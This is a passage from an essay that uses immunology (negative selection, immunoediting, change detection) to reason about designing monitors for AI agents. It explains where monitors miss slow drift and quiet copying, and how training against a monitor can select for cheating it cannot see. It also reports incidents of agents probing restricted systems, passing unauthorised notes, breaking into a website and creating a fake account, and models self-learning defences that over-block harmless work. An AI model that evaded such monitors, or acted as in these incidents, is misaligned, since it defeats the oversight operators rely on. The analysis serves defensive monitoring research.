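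Their best evidence comes from innate immune cells. Natural killer cells attack cells that have lost their MHC class I molecules, which healthy cells use to display fragments of their proteins. But natural killer cells leave such cells alone if they developed in an animal without these molecules, or after researchers move them into one. Macrophages, which engulf germs and debris, behave similarly. Red blood cells normally carry a protein called CD47 that stops macrophages from eating them. A normal mouse's macrophages eat red cells that lack CD47, but the macrophages of a mouse that never had CD47 don't. In both examples, the immune cell's response to the same target depends on what it is used to.

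The theory predicts a strong response to anything that appears suddenly, a fading response if it persists, and tolerance of anything that appears slowly. Autoimmune disease is hard for the theory to explain, because the attack can last for years although the body's own molecules are always present. Pradeu and colleagues suggest that the targets may keep changing, or that the body displays them only intermittently, and they acknowledge that nobody had tested this. To explain why the immune system tolerates the new molecules of puberty and pregnancy, they suppose that these appear gradually and in small amounts. These answers may be right, but they make the theory harder to refute, which was one of Pradeu's complaints about the danger model. Although the evidence for T and B cells is also weaker, *The discontinuity theory of immunity* (Pradeu and Vivier, 2016) presents change detection as a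 principle for the whole immune system.

Mauffette Denis, Mochulska and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity*, asked whether T cells could respond to speed in this way. Their simplest model has two equations:

dI/dt = 1 + I(r − T)

dT/dt = κI + T(αI − 1)

Here I is the number of infected cells and T is the number of T cells attacking them, both in rescaled units. Infected cells appear at a constant rate (the 1), multiply at rate r and die when T cells kill them. Infected cells also recruit new T cells at a rate set by κ and make existing ones multiply at a rate set by α, while T cells die at a steady rate. The model also needs a rule that the infection dies out if I falls below a minimum.

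In simulations, a fast-growing infection drives T cell numbers so high that they push the infection below the minimum size, and it dies out. A slow-growing infection provokes a weaker response and persists in a lasting balance with the T cells. The boundary between these outcomes is sharp and, over a wide range of starting sizes, depends only on the growth rate r, although a large enough initial dose always leads to clearance. Without the rule that infections below the minimum die out, every simulated infection becomes chronic, so the result depends heavily on what happens when few infected cells are left.

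The model also predicts that tolerance can spread from one threat to another. When a slow infection was already established, T cells often failed to clear a faster one that they also recognised, even though they would have cleared it had it come alone. Mauffette Denis and colleagues suggest that a tumour could likewise grow slowly until the body tolerates it and then speed up. This prediction still needs to be tested in experiments.

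A monitor based on the discontinuity theory would compare an agent's current behaviour with its recent behaviour and raise an alarm when it changes quickly. It could catch an agent that has valid credentials but suddenly starts creating accounts or contacting strangers. It would also raise false alarms whenever the operator installed a new model or assigned a new kind of work.

The greater weakness of monitoring for sudden changes is that it can miss slow drift. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if the rate of rule-breaking doubles within a week. If the rate rises by 10% a week, the alarm never sounds, even though the rate grows about 140-fold in a year. Something like this may happen while a model is in training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that attempts to probe restricted parts of the system became more common during the run, and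 that training then reinforced them.

Unlike the body, engineers can keep a fixed record of how an approved version of the agent behaved, and compare the agent's current behaviour with that record as well as with last week's behaviour. In the example, the alarm would sound in week eight. Engineers have to update the record when the agent's job changes, and a person should approve each update, because automatic updates would turn the record into another moving baseline.

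### Reacting to fast growth

Arias, Herrero and colleagues (2015), in *The growth threshold conjecture*, start from two facts about T cells in an ordinary infection. Their numbers swell and then shrink back, and they go on rising for a while after the germ has gone. A weight on a spring behaves similarly, so Arias and colleagues borrowed its equation:

T″(t) = −kT(t) + λP(t)

P′(t) = αP(t) − βT(t)P(t)

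T is the number of active T cells and P is the number of germs. T″ is the acceleration of the T cell count, or how quickly its growth rate is changing. Germs push the count upwards (λP) and the "spring" pulls it back towards zero (−kT). Since the germs control the acceleration, the count has momentum and keeps rising after they disappear. In the second equation, germs multiply at rate α and T cells kill them at a rate set by β.

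When the germs multiply quickly, the push keeps T cells expanding until the infection is gone. When they multiply slowly, the push is too weak to overcome the spring, so the T cells decline early and the germs survive. But T cells that bind their target very strongly clear it at any growth rate. Arias and colleagues therefore reinterpret negative selection, the process that discards some self-reactive T cells before they enter circulation. They propose that it removes the cells that would attack even slow-growing targets, leaving cells that tolerate anything that grows no faster than healthy tissue.

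The conjecture concerns a later stage than the discontinuity theory, which mainly explains how innate cells become active. It does not require individual T cells to measure growth, because the result comes from the whole population. It would help explain why dormant tumours and many slow-growing germs persist. But Arias and colleagues did no new experiments, and they chose the spring because it is mathematically simple, without identifying a mechanism in the body that works like one.

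A monitor built on this idea would measure how quickly a behaviour multiplies, for example by counting the runs that show it, the machines it reaches or the accounts it creates. A monitor that watches one agent at a time can't do this. The approach suits OpenAI's incident, in which many agents took part and serious unauthorised communication became more common during training. It would have been less useful at AISI, where most of the trouble came from one agent, and it can't detect a single disastrous act.

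The table compares the four possible triggers on some simple cases.

| Case | Foreign input | Damage | Abrupt change | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database without warning | No alarm | Alarm afterwards | Alarm | No alarm |
| Cheating becomes slightly more common every week | No alarm | Alarm only if something breaks | No alarm | No alarm |
| An agent copies private files it is allowed to read | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm only if this is unusual for it | No alarm |
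| A forbidden activity multiplies across many runs | Alarm only if outside text prompted it | Late alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The operator installs a harmless new model | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| Many users start the same harmless task at once | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

None of the triggers reliably catches slow cheating or quiet copying. A fixed record of approved behaviour helps with slow cheating, and narrow permissions like those Bhushan recommends help with quiet copying.

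### How the body deals with tumours

A tumour is the closest biological parallel to an agent that goes wrong by itself, and its cells carry mostly normal molecules. In 1909 the physician Paul Ehrlich suggested that the immune system still destroys many cancers before anyone notices them. Burnet and the physician Lewis Thomas developed the idea in the late 1950s, and it became known as immune surveillance.

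The first tests of surveillance did not support it. If it worked, mice with weak immune systems should have had more cancer, but mice born without a thymus, the organ where T cells mature, got no more tumours from a cancer-causing chemical than normal mice did. *Role of Hypoxia in the Interferon Response* attributes the failures of the 1970s partly to the fact that the animals still had some working immunity.

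Later experiments used mice with more precise defects. Mice without the gene RAG-2 can't assemble lymphocyte receptors, so they have no T or B cells. They were more prone to tumours caused by the same chemical, and *Exposure of Immunogenic Tumor Antigens in Surrendered Immunity* reports that such mice also developed tumours without any chemical. By 15 to 16 months of age, 50% had benign growths in the intestine, 35% had intestinal cancer and 15% had lung cancer. Mice without interferon-gamma, a signalling protein that lymphocytes release, were also more prone to chemically caused tumours. In *The impact of regulatory T cells on carcinogen-induced sarcogenesis*, 70% of normal mice had tumours 200 days after an injection of the chemical, while every mouse without interferon-gamma had one by day 160.

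These results show that immunity prevents some tumours, but many animals with healthy immune systems still get cancer. To investigate why, Shankaran and colleagues (2001) took chemically induced tumours from normal mice and from mice without RAG-2, and transplanted them into normal mice that had never had a tumour. All the tumours from normal mice grew, but the new hosts' immune systems rejected about 40% of the tumours from mice without RAG-2. Both kinds grew in hosts without lymphocytes, so the rejected tumours were capable of growing.

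This is probably because a normal immune system removes the tumours it recognises most easily and leaves the rest. A mouse without lymphocytes removes none, so its tumours include many that a normal mouse would have destroyed. The other 60% had never faced T or B cells either, yet normal mice failed to reject them, so a tumour can be hard to recognise from the start.

In 2002 Gavin Dunn, Robert Schreiber and their colleagues called this process immunoediting and divided it into three phases. In elimination, immune cells destroy the abnormal cells they recognise. In equilibrium, the immune system keeps the surviving cells from growing into a detectable tumour, sometimes for a long time, while they continue to mutate. In escape, variants that the immune system can no longer recognise or control grow into a detectable tumour.

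Tumours also test the three theories. Matzinger first argued that tumours provoke no immune response because they consist of healthy, growing cells that send no alarm signals. The mouse experiments contradict this. According to *The danger theory*, altered molecules, not damage, seem to provoke the response. The discontinuity theory fits better, since it predicts both an attack on the new molecules and a weaker attack if they persist. The growth threshold conjecture can explain dormant tumours but has more trouble with the fast-growing ones that kill patients, unless those tumours weaken the attack in some other way. Germs and tumours have many ways of doing this, which need a separate discussion.

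### Models selected under monitoring

Developers also select among models. They train many versions, discard some and adjust others, and may use a monitor's alarms to decide which. Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 candidate models cheat, and the developer discards every model that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 8 of the 10 cheating models and none of the honest ones, 92 models remain and two of them cheat. The selection has reduced the share of cheating models from 10% to about 2%, but the monitor now detects no cheating, so its results no longer give a fair estimate of how much remains.

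Training can make this effect stronger than a single round of discarding would. If the monitor's verdict is part of the training reward, every adjustment favours behaviour the monitor accepts, including any bad behaviour it misses. After its incident, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which directly addresses a cause of the incident. They also make it important to have another way of checking the result.

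The transplant experiment suggests how to measure the problem. A developer could train one group of models with the monitor's verdicts included in the training score and a similar group without them, then check both groups with the monitor and with an independent method, such as having experts read complete logs. If the independent check finds equal amounts of cheating in both groups but the monitor finds less in the first, training has taught the models to cheat in ways the monitor misses. If both checks find less cheating in the first group, training has reduced cheating. The independent check corresponds to the mouse without lymphocytes because it shows cheating whether or not the monitor can recognise it.

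Equilibrium has a counterpart too. OpenAI found that running its models with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. The models themselves were unchanged, so the tendency could return wherever someone ran them without those protections. A low rate of incidents in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

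A developer can do more about a misbehaving model than an immune system can do about a tumour. Training can improve a model's tendencies, whereas an immune system can only kill or restrain a tumour cell. Tumour cells vary through random mutation, but a developer chooses the training tasks and can fix the ones that reward cheating. The developer can also return to an earlier version of the model, which no patient can do with a tissue. Finally, an immune system inevitably selects among the cells it attacks, but a developer can keep one monitor out of training and out of every decision about which model to keep, so that its readings stay informative.

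## Building detectors and screening them against normal behaviour

A monitor needs detectors for whatever its designer wants it to react to. A detector is one unit of recognition, such as a single immune receptor or a single rule, classifier or stored pattern in a monitor. The body makes its T cell receptors at random and then discards many of those that react to its own molecules. Computer scientists copied both steps in 1994. Random generation has worked badly on complex data, but screening detectors is still useful for monitoring AI agents, as long as the designer understands how little passing the screen guarantees.

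### How the thymus screens T cells

Future T cells travel from the bone marrow to the thymus, where they multiply, assemble their receptors and go through two tests. *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* (Yates, 2014) reviews how many pass. The first test, positive selection, keeps cells whose receptors can bind to the body's own MHC molecules and the fragments they display. A receptor that can't do this is useless, because T cells recognise only what MHC molecules display. About 75% to 80% of the cells fail and die.

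The second test, negative selection, kills cells that bind too strongly to a displayed fragment of the body's own proteins. In most studies, 20% to 50% of the cells that passed the first test survive the second. Overall, 5% or fewer of the cells that enter testing leave the thymus as mature T cells. Most of these figures come from mice.

Negative selection needs samples of self but not of any germ. This attracted computer scientists, who wanted to detect attacks nobody had seen before.

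### The algorithm of 1994

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues turned negative selection into a program that detects changes to files. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

The program cuts a file into segments of equal length, which serve as self. It generates random strings of the same length, discards any that match a segment and keeps the rest as detectors. It then repeatedly compares the detectors with the file. No detector matched the original file, so a match means the file has changed.

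In one small example, the file consists of the segments 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100, 0010, 1001 and 0011. The program generates the random strings 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. It discards 1000 and 1001, which occur in the file, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus later changes the last segment from 0011 to 0111, the detector 0111 matches the changed segment.

Two long strings very rarely match exactly, so in practice a detector matches any string that agrees with it in at least r adjacent positions. This gives each detector a form of cross-reactivity. With strings of 32 bits and r = 8, two random strings match about 5% of the time.

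Forrest and colleagues worked out how many random candidates the program has to generate. Pm is the probability that two random strings match, Ns is the number of self segments, and Pf is the probability that the finished set of detectors misses a random change. A candidate survives screening if it matches none of the segments, which has probability (1 − Pm)^Ns. To keep the chance of a miss down to Pf, the program needs about −ln(Pf)/Pm surviving detectors, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the number of detectors by the share of candidates that survive gives

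candidates needed = −ln(Pf) / (Pm × (1 − Pm)^Ns)

The table shows the results for Pf = 0.1, which means that the detectors catch 90% of random changes.

| Self segments (Ns) | Match probability (Pm) | Detectors needed | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 2,300 | about 6,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | about 2,300 | about 51 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | about 23,000 | about 63,000 |

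The second row shows the method's main weakness, which is that a file ten times as large needs no more detectors, but only about one candidate in 22,000 survives screening. Forrest and colleagues propose making the detectors narrower as the file grows, so that Pm stays close to 1/Ns, as in the third row. Far more candidates then survive, but each one covers less, so the program needs ten times as many detectors.

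In a test with 128 random segments, the program needed an average of 34,915 candidates to obtain 46 detectors, close to the predicted 33,561. The detectors missed 15.7% of random changes, compared with a predicted 9.4%. This may be because the formula treats the detectors as independent, although they were all screened against the same segments and so tend to detect the same changes. A real virus was easier to detect. It changed the first five bytes of a 655-segment program file and added 300 bytes at the end, which produced about 76 unfamiliar segments, almost all of them in the added bytes. Ten detectors found the change in all 100 trials.

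The method works only under conditions that AI agents rarely meet. The protected data must be fairly stable and must be uncorrupted when the program makes its detectors. Forrest and colleagues also note that the detectors would miss a virus built entirely from segments already in the file. Detectors for AI agents would likewise miss harm done through a series of individually ordinary steps.

### Why random detectors fail on complex data

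Later versions of the algorithm describe each event by a set of measurements instead of a string. With n measurements, each scaled between 0 and 1, an event is a point in an n-dimensional cube. A detector is a ball in that cube, and the program treats any event inside a ball as abnormal.

Stibor, Timmis and Eckert show in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems* that balls fill high-dimensional cubes poorly. The largest circle that fits in a square covers 79% of it, and the largest ball that fits in an ordinary cube fills 52% of it. In 41 dimensions, the largest ball that fits fills less than 10^−21 of the cube. A larger ball has more volume, but most of that volume lies outside the cube, and the ball still misses most of the cube's corners, where nearly all the space is.

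They used this to explain a test on a 41-dimensional problem in which negative selection had found only 1% to 2% of the anomalies. The program had stopped after generating an average of 1.4 detectors. The detectors were supposed to cover 80% of the space, but the program estimated their coverage from about five random points, which was far too few. It raised no false alarms, but this is uninformative because the program had already seen all the normal data in the test.

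Negative selection's main selling point is that it learns from normal examples alone, but Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that it also needed abnormal examples to become accurate. A one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical tool that draws a boundary around the normal data, needed only normal ones. Stibor had begun a doctorate hoping to build an intrusion detector with negative selection, but concluded in the resulting thesis, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2006), that the method suits neither anomaly detection nor network intrusion detection. Stibor also complained that researchers had mostly compared versions of the method with one another instead of with established statistical methods.

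Normal behaviour takes up a tiny part of a space with many dimensions, so it is easier to describe than everything else is to cover. An agent's log can have far more than 41 features, which makes random detectors a poor choice for monitoring agents. But detectors made in other ways still need screening. Someone who writes a rule after a known incident, or asks a model to propose one, still has to check whether the rule flags harmless work.

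Slips, an intrusion detection system for computer networks, uses negative selection in this more limited way. Its design documents describe building candidate detectors from confirmed attacks and then testing them on harmless data. If a candidate raises too many false alarms, the system rejects it or restricts it to narrower circumstances.

### How many self-reactive T cells survive

For decades, most immunologists believed that negative selection removed nearly all self-reactive T cells. Much of the evidence came from mice engineered so that all their T cells carried the same self-reactive receptor. Most of these cells died in the thymus. Sodi and colleagues caution that such mice have far more cells with one receptor than any normal animal, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when those cells are rare.

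In *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes* (2015), Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested in people whether negative selection removes almost all self-reactive T cells. They counted the CD8 T cells that recognise a fragment of a protein whose gene is on the Y chromosome. The fragment is self for men and foreign for women, so efficient negative selection should leave men with almost no such cells. These cells averaged 1 in 200,000 CD8 T cells in nine men and 1 in 68,000 in seven women, so they were only about three times as common in the women. An average man would have about a million of them.

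Yu and colleagues left an eighth woman out of the average because she had recently given birth to a son and had a count of 1 in 350. Earlier pregnancies could have raised some of the other women's counts too. If so, negative selection removes an even smaller share of these cells than the comparison suggests.

When grown in the laboratory with a strong stimulus, the men's cells killed male cells about as well as the women's cells did. But cells taken straight from men's blood responded poorly to the fragment, so something other than deletion was holding them back.

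So many self-reactive T cells may survive partly because each T cell meets only a small sample of self. It spends a few days in the part of the thymus where negative selection finishes, and each cell it meets there displays only some of the body's proteins. Sodi and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that a human T cell may meet only 1% to 5% of self fragments. Nobody has measured this directly. If the estimate is right, each T cell is screened against a different sample, and one that passes may still react to many fragments it never met.

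They also find little evidence of true gaps in the repertoire, meaning fragments that no T cell can recognise because negative selection has removed every match. Gaps are hard to find because most receptors are unique to one person, so when a receptor is missing, the body usually never made it. Yu and colleagues checked one suspected gap, a version of a hepatitis C virus fragment that other researchers had reported as a blind spot. They put each of the 20 amino acids in turn at one position in the fragment and found T cells for all 20 versions among their blood donors.

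*Cross-Reactivity of TCR Repertoire* (Degauque, Brouard and Soulillou, 2016) argues that evolution favoured a T cell repertoire without gaps because infections, especially in childhood, threaten a population more than autoimmune disease does. This is plausible, since many germ fragments differ from the nearest human fragment by only one amino acid, and removing every T cell that reacts to the human fragment could leave none that react to the germ's. But the thymus might also fail to remove some of these cells just because it has too little time to test every cell against every human fragment.

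Even incomplete screening can prevent a great deal of harm, as a rare inherited disease shows. A gene called AIRE makes certain cells in the thymus produce proteins that otherwise occur only in particular tissues, so that developing T cells can be screened against them. People with two defective copies of the gene usually develop autoimmune disease in several organs, often including the parathyroid and adrenal glands.

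AIRE deficiency doesn't show how much of this protection comes from deletion, because displaying the body's own proteins in the thymus also helps produce regulatory T cells. *CD4 T cell tolerance to tissue restricted self antigens* (Legoux et al., 2015) found that, in mice, tolerance of some lung and intestinal proteins depended on regulatory T cells rather than deletion. Repeated exposure to the protein broke this tolerance, whereas tolerance based on deletion held. The body therefore needs other controls for the cells that screening misses, but deletion appears to be more durable where it occurs.

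### Learning from an incomplete sample

A T cell may meet only a small part of self during negative selection. Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020), in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?*, asked whether the process could also reduce attacks on self fragments that the T cells never met. This would be a form of generalisation, similar to how a child who has heard a limited number of English sentences can recognise a new one as English.

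They first tried it on language. Their simulated repertoire contained all of the roughly 400 million six-character strings that can be made from the letters a to z and a sign for spaces and punctuation. Each string was a detector that reacted to any six-character piece of text matching it in at least t adjacent positions. They deleted every detector that reacted to any of 500 pieces of *Moby Dick*, about a page of text, and tested the remaining detectors on new pieces of English and of Xhosa, a South African language.

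With t = 3, more of the surviving detectors reacted to Xhosa than to English, and most of the strings that drew the strongest response were Xhosa. The method generalised because English repeats its letter patterns. A detector that matched "ing" in one piece of *Moby Dick* would also have reacted to "ing" in the same position elsewhere, so deleting it protected English text outside the sample.

This worked only when cross-reactivity was intermediate. With t = 6, each detector reacted only to its exact copy, so screening on one page did not reduce reactions to the next. With t = 1, a detector reacted to any string that shared a single letter with it in the right place, and screening often deleted the whole repertoire. Immunologists already had another reason to think T cells must be cross-reactive. Degauque and colleagues cite a calculation that a person would need more than 500 kg of T cells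 if each receptor recognised only one fragment. Wortel and colleagues add that cross-reactivity lets screening also protect fragments it has not tested.

Screening also requires the two kinds of text to differ. To measure this, Wortel and colleagues linked any two strings that shared enough detectors, and calculated what share of each string's neighbours came from its own language. Concordance is the average of these shares. For two random sets of English strings it is 0.5, so a string's neighbours don't indicate which set it came from. For English and Xhosa it was 0.81. Across the languages they tried, concordance predicted almost perfectly how well screening would work. The method could not distinguish the English of *Moby Dick* from the English of the Bible.

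They then replaced the text with the middle six amino acids of human and HIV fragments. With t = 4, each simulated receptor reacted to about one fragment in 55,000, reasonably close to an experimental estimate of one in 30,000. This problem was much harder than the language problem. Concordance was barely above the level for two random sets of human fragments, and well below that for modern and medieval English. Most HIV fragments had many human neighbours, and none had an HIV neighbour. Even after screening on a large random sample of human fragments, the surviving receptors reacted only slightly more to HIV fragments than to human ones. Seven other pathogens gave similar results.

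Many human fragments are near-duplicates that delete the same receptors, so a random sample includes many duplicates and leaves out many unusual fragments. Wortel and colleagues computed samples that deleted as many different self-reactive receptors as possible, and these separated human from HIV fragments much better than random samples did. A simpler rule, favouring fragments with rare amino acids, also helped substantially for every pathogen tested and required no information about the pathogens.

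The rule even worked when the "foreign" fragments were human ones that the researchers had set aside at random, so in this case the receptors were not detecting any real difference between self and foreign. It probably worked because the sample included many unusual human fragments, so those left untested were mostly common ones that near-duplicates in the sample already protected, while the set-aside group still contained unusual fragments that nothing protected.

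Nobody knows whether the thymus favours unusual fragments. The best test would be to give animals two sets of fragments, one more repetitive than the other, and compare the resulting T cells, but researchers can't yet control the thymus that precisely. Wortel and colleagues think that screening alone cannot reliably separate self from foreign, even with a well-chosen sample. They think the body's other controls build on screening.

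### Choosing harmless test cases

The logs of an AI agent probably have a similar structure, with many near-duplicates and a few unusual cases. Suppose one harmless task in 5,000 is an emergency repair in which the agent legitimately changes access rights at night, and an operator tests a new detector on 1,000 harmless tasks drawn at random from the log. There is an 82% chance that the sample contains no such repair. A detector that blocks every such repair could then raise no false alarms in the test and still stop the agent during an emergency.

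A better method is to group similar tasks and take a few from each group, however rare. The operator should also add harmless cases that closely resemble misconduct, such as an authorised security scan, a requested bulk deletion or the creation of test accounts. These cases are the most likely to reveal that a detector is too broad.

A varied sample overrepresents rare tasks, so the share of it that a detector blocks is not the detector's false positive rate in daily use. The operator can use the varied sample to find which kinds of harmless work the detector would stop, but also needs a random sample of daily use to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm.

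The result on cross-reactivity applies to how broad a detector should be. A rule that matches the exact text of one harmful command will pass almost any screening, but it will miss the same command with a different file name. At the other extreme, reacting to every outgoing connection will catch many attacks but fail screening. Useful rules lie between these extremes, and the designer has to find them by testing on both new examples of misconduct and harmless work.

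Before building any detectors, the designer can check concordance by mixing equal numbers of harmless and harmful cases, finding the nearest neighbours of each harmful case and counting how many of them are also harmful. If only about half are, the chosen features don't separate the two groups, and screening is unlikely to help. The monitor then needs different information, such as a longer sequence of actions or a record of who authorised them. In the UK exercise, for example, creating an account was an ordinary action in itself, but it was misconduct because the account was a fake identity on a real website and nobody had permitted it.

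The samples also have to be clean, as Forrest and colleagues required of their files. If a log contains misconduct that nobody has noticed, screening will discard the detectors that could have caught it. Mice infected with a virus in the womb later tolerate it for a similar reason. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another unauthorised notes two months before they broke into Hugging Face. If someone had used the logs from those weeks as examples of normal behaviour, screening would have removed any detector that reacted to the notes.

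### What the Thymus Simulator can assure

The Thymus Simulator in the Agent-Native Immune System applies negative selection to AI agents. Shen and colleagues have it generate a collection of harmless agent behaviour and accept a candidate defence only if it meets two conditions:

harmless actions blocked / harmless actions tested < τ

consistency score after ≥ consistency score before − ε

Here τ is the earlier 1% to 5% limit on wrongful blocking. The consistency score is the share of the agent's reasoning steps that fit its stated goal, and ε is the largest drop in this score that the designer will accept. The second condition is meant to catch defences that disrupt the agent's reasoning without blocking anything. This is a particular risk when a defence adjusts the model's internal workings.

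Meeting the first condition can give statistical assurance if the test cases are a random sample of the agent's future work. If a defence blocks none of 300 such cases, we can be 95% confident that it will block less than 1% of harmless actions in use. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how rare misbehaviour is.

Smaller collections give much weaker assurance. A defence that blocks 2% of harmless actions overall has a 13% chance of blocking none in a set of 100, and so meeting a 1% limit. The Agent-Native Immune System makes such lucky passes more likely because it proposes several defences at a time and refines the ones that fail. If it submitted 100 different defences that each blocked 2% of harmless actions, about 13 would pass. Repeated refinement on the same cases also favours defences that suit those particular cases. A final test on cases that no earlier round has used would catch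 many of these errors.

But a random sample of an agent's future work is hard to obtain. The body's own proteins change little over a lifetime, and Forrest and colleagues limited their method to fairly stable files. An agent may get new tools, new users and new kinds of tasks every month. The simulator also generates its own test cases, so a defence that blocks some kind of harmless work could pass because the simulator never produced that kind.

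Shen and colleagues partly address this by letting the collection grow with the agent's operating history. But that history is biased towards what existing defences allowed. If one of them wrongly blocks a certain kind of work, no successful example of that work enters the collection, and a new defence with the same fault would pass the screening. To correct this, people have to review blocked actions and add the harmless ones to the collection.

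The acceptance rule also sets no minimum for usefulness. A defence that does nothing passes, since it blocks no harmless actions and leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged. The thymus does set a minimum, removing receptors that can't bind to MHC molecules, although it doesn't test the rest against germs. Shen and colleagues plan to measure effectiveness elsewhere in their system, using simulated attacks. The rule could easily include a third condition, requiring each defence to stop the incident that prompted it and several variations that its designers had not used to build it.

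The thymus tests each T cell only once, against a small sample, before the cell leaves. Engineers have no reason to copy these limits, because software can check every detector against every stored case as often as necessary. The Slips documents recommend keeping large collections of harmless data and repeating the test after each refinement, because a refinement can widen what a detector matches. The test is also worth repeating whenever the agent's work changes. After deployment, Slips tracks detectors and narrows or switches off those that begin to raise too many false alarms. For an agent with open-ended work, these later checks matter as much as the first screening, because they cover harmless work that nobody thought to test.

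## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector that has passed screening still needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which it raises an alarm. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their Agent-Native Immune System has to trade missed attacks against wrongful blocks, and say that formal methods for finding the best setting are underdeveloped. Their "Autoimmunity Rate" is the share of harmless actions that a defence blocks. The name implies that autoimmune disease is a kind of false positive, which is only partly right.

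### Autoimmune disease and false alarms

The comparison fits because both errors harm what the defender is supposed to protect. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and a monitor that blocks an emergency repair harms the operator who installed it.

But autoimmune disease is a sustained attack by a growing number of cells. The response to a virus subsides once the virus is gone, but T cells that respond to one of the body's own proteins usually can't eliminate that protein, so it keeps stimulating them. Most autoimmune diseases are incurable and need lifelong treatment. By contrast, a false alarm from a fixed classifier usually ends when someone dismisses it, and it doesn't make the next one more likely.

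Healthy people carry many self-reactive T cells, so recognising the body's own molecules is not enough to cause disease either. In *Dormant pathogenic CD4+ T cells are prevalent in the peripheral repertoire*, Cebula, Kuczma and colleagues (2019) removed the regulatory T cells from adult mice. More than 80% of the remaining CD4 T cells became activated, and the mice developed fatal autoimmunity within a week. The team also grew cell lines from mice bred to have less varied receptors. About 37% of the lines from mice without working regulatory T cells reacted to the body's own molecules, compared with fewer than 0.5% of the lines from healthy mice. Some lines from the healthy mice had exactly the same receptors as the reactive lines, so the loss of regulation had lowered the cells' threshold for reacting without changing what they could recognise.

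A defence that learns from its own mistaken alarms is the monitoring failure that most resembles autoimmune disease. Suppose an agent is replacing old passwords at the user's request, and the self-audit in Shen and colleagues' design flags this as an anomaly. The system writes a rule that blocks the replacement. The agent tries again, and the log now contains repeated unauthorised tool calls, a pattern the self-audit looks for. The system may then write a broader rule and share it with other agents. Screening would stop some of these rules, because it tests whether a rule blocks too much known harmless work. But it doesn't test whether the original alarm was correct, and the published procedure has no step in which a person checks that.

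Such errors die out if k, the average number of further false alarms that each false alarm causes through the rules learned from it, is below 1. If k is 0.5, a false alarm and all those that follow from it total two on average. If k is 1.2, each round of false alarms is larger than the last, growing about sixfold over ten rounds. An operator can estimate k by recording which learned rule produced each alarm and having people check a sample of the alarms. If the system learns only from incidents that a person has confirmed, k should stay close to zero.

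### Why rare misbehaviour produces mostly false alarms

Even a monitor that never learns from its mistakes can raise far too many alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful actions with a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 harmful actions and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. In general:

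share of alarms that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. When misbehaviour is this rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% adds one real alarm a day, but reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 9,000 false ones.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
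|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 9 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | about 1 in 2 |

The first two rows show the ends of the 1% to 5% range that Shen and colleagues suggest for the maximum Autoimmunity Rate. If each alarm took a person five minutes to check, a 1% rate would require more than 100 full-time reviewers, and a 5% rate more than 500.

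If the defence blocks actions without review, its false alarms disrupt users' work. At a 1% false alarm rate, a task of 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, and at 5% the chance is over 99%. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice errors probably cluster, so some tasks would be blocked repeatedly and others not at all. Either way, an operator would learn more from a limit on false alarms per day or per task than from a percentage of actions.

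### Weighing the cost of each error

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this reasoning to explain why the body so often responds with pain, vomiting or anxiety when there is no danger. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because a missed fire would be far worse. Nesse's rule is to respond whenever

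p > CR / CD

where p is the probability of danger, CR is the cost of responding and CD is the cost of the danger if there is no response. Suppose that running away from a noise costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs the equivalent of 10,000. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. For a noise just above that threshold, about 99% of the responses will be false alarms, and the animal is still right to run.

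In the monitoring example, an alarm has a 0.09% chance of being real, so responding is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than about 1,100 times as much as the response. A five-minute check that costs $5 is worthwhile if the average harmful action would cost more than about $5,600. If suspending every agent costs $20,000, the harm would have to cost more than $22 million. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* presents such choices as a decision tree and points out that the best decision can be to ignore an alarm, or to act when there is none. For example, an operator might require a person to approve every deletion of a customer database, however harmless it looks.

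Nesse's rule assumes that the response prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e, the threshold rises to CR / (e × CD). A check made after an agent has sent private files to a stranger prevents very little, so it needs much stronger evidence to be worthwhile than a check made beforehand.

The rule also depends heavily on CD, which is often the hardest number to estimate. If someone believes an agent could cause a catastrophe, almost any suspicion justifies almost any response under the rule. The rule is more useful for comparing actions within one system. Reading a public web page and changing an administrator's password should have different thresholds, even if nobody can say exactly how bad either mistake would be.

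### The same trade-off in the body

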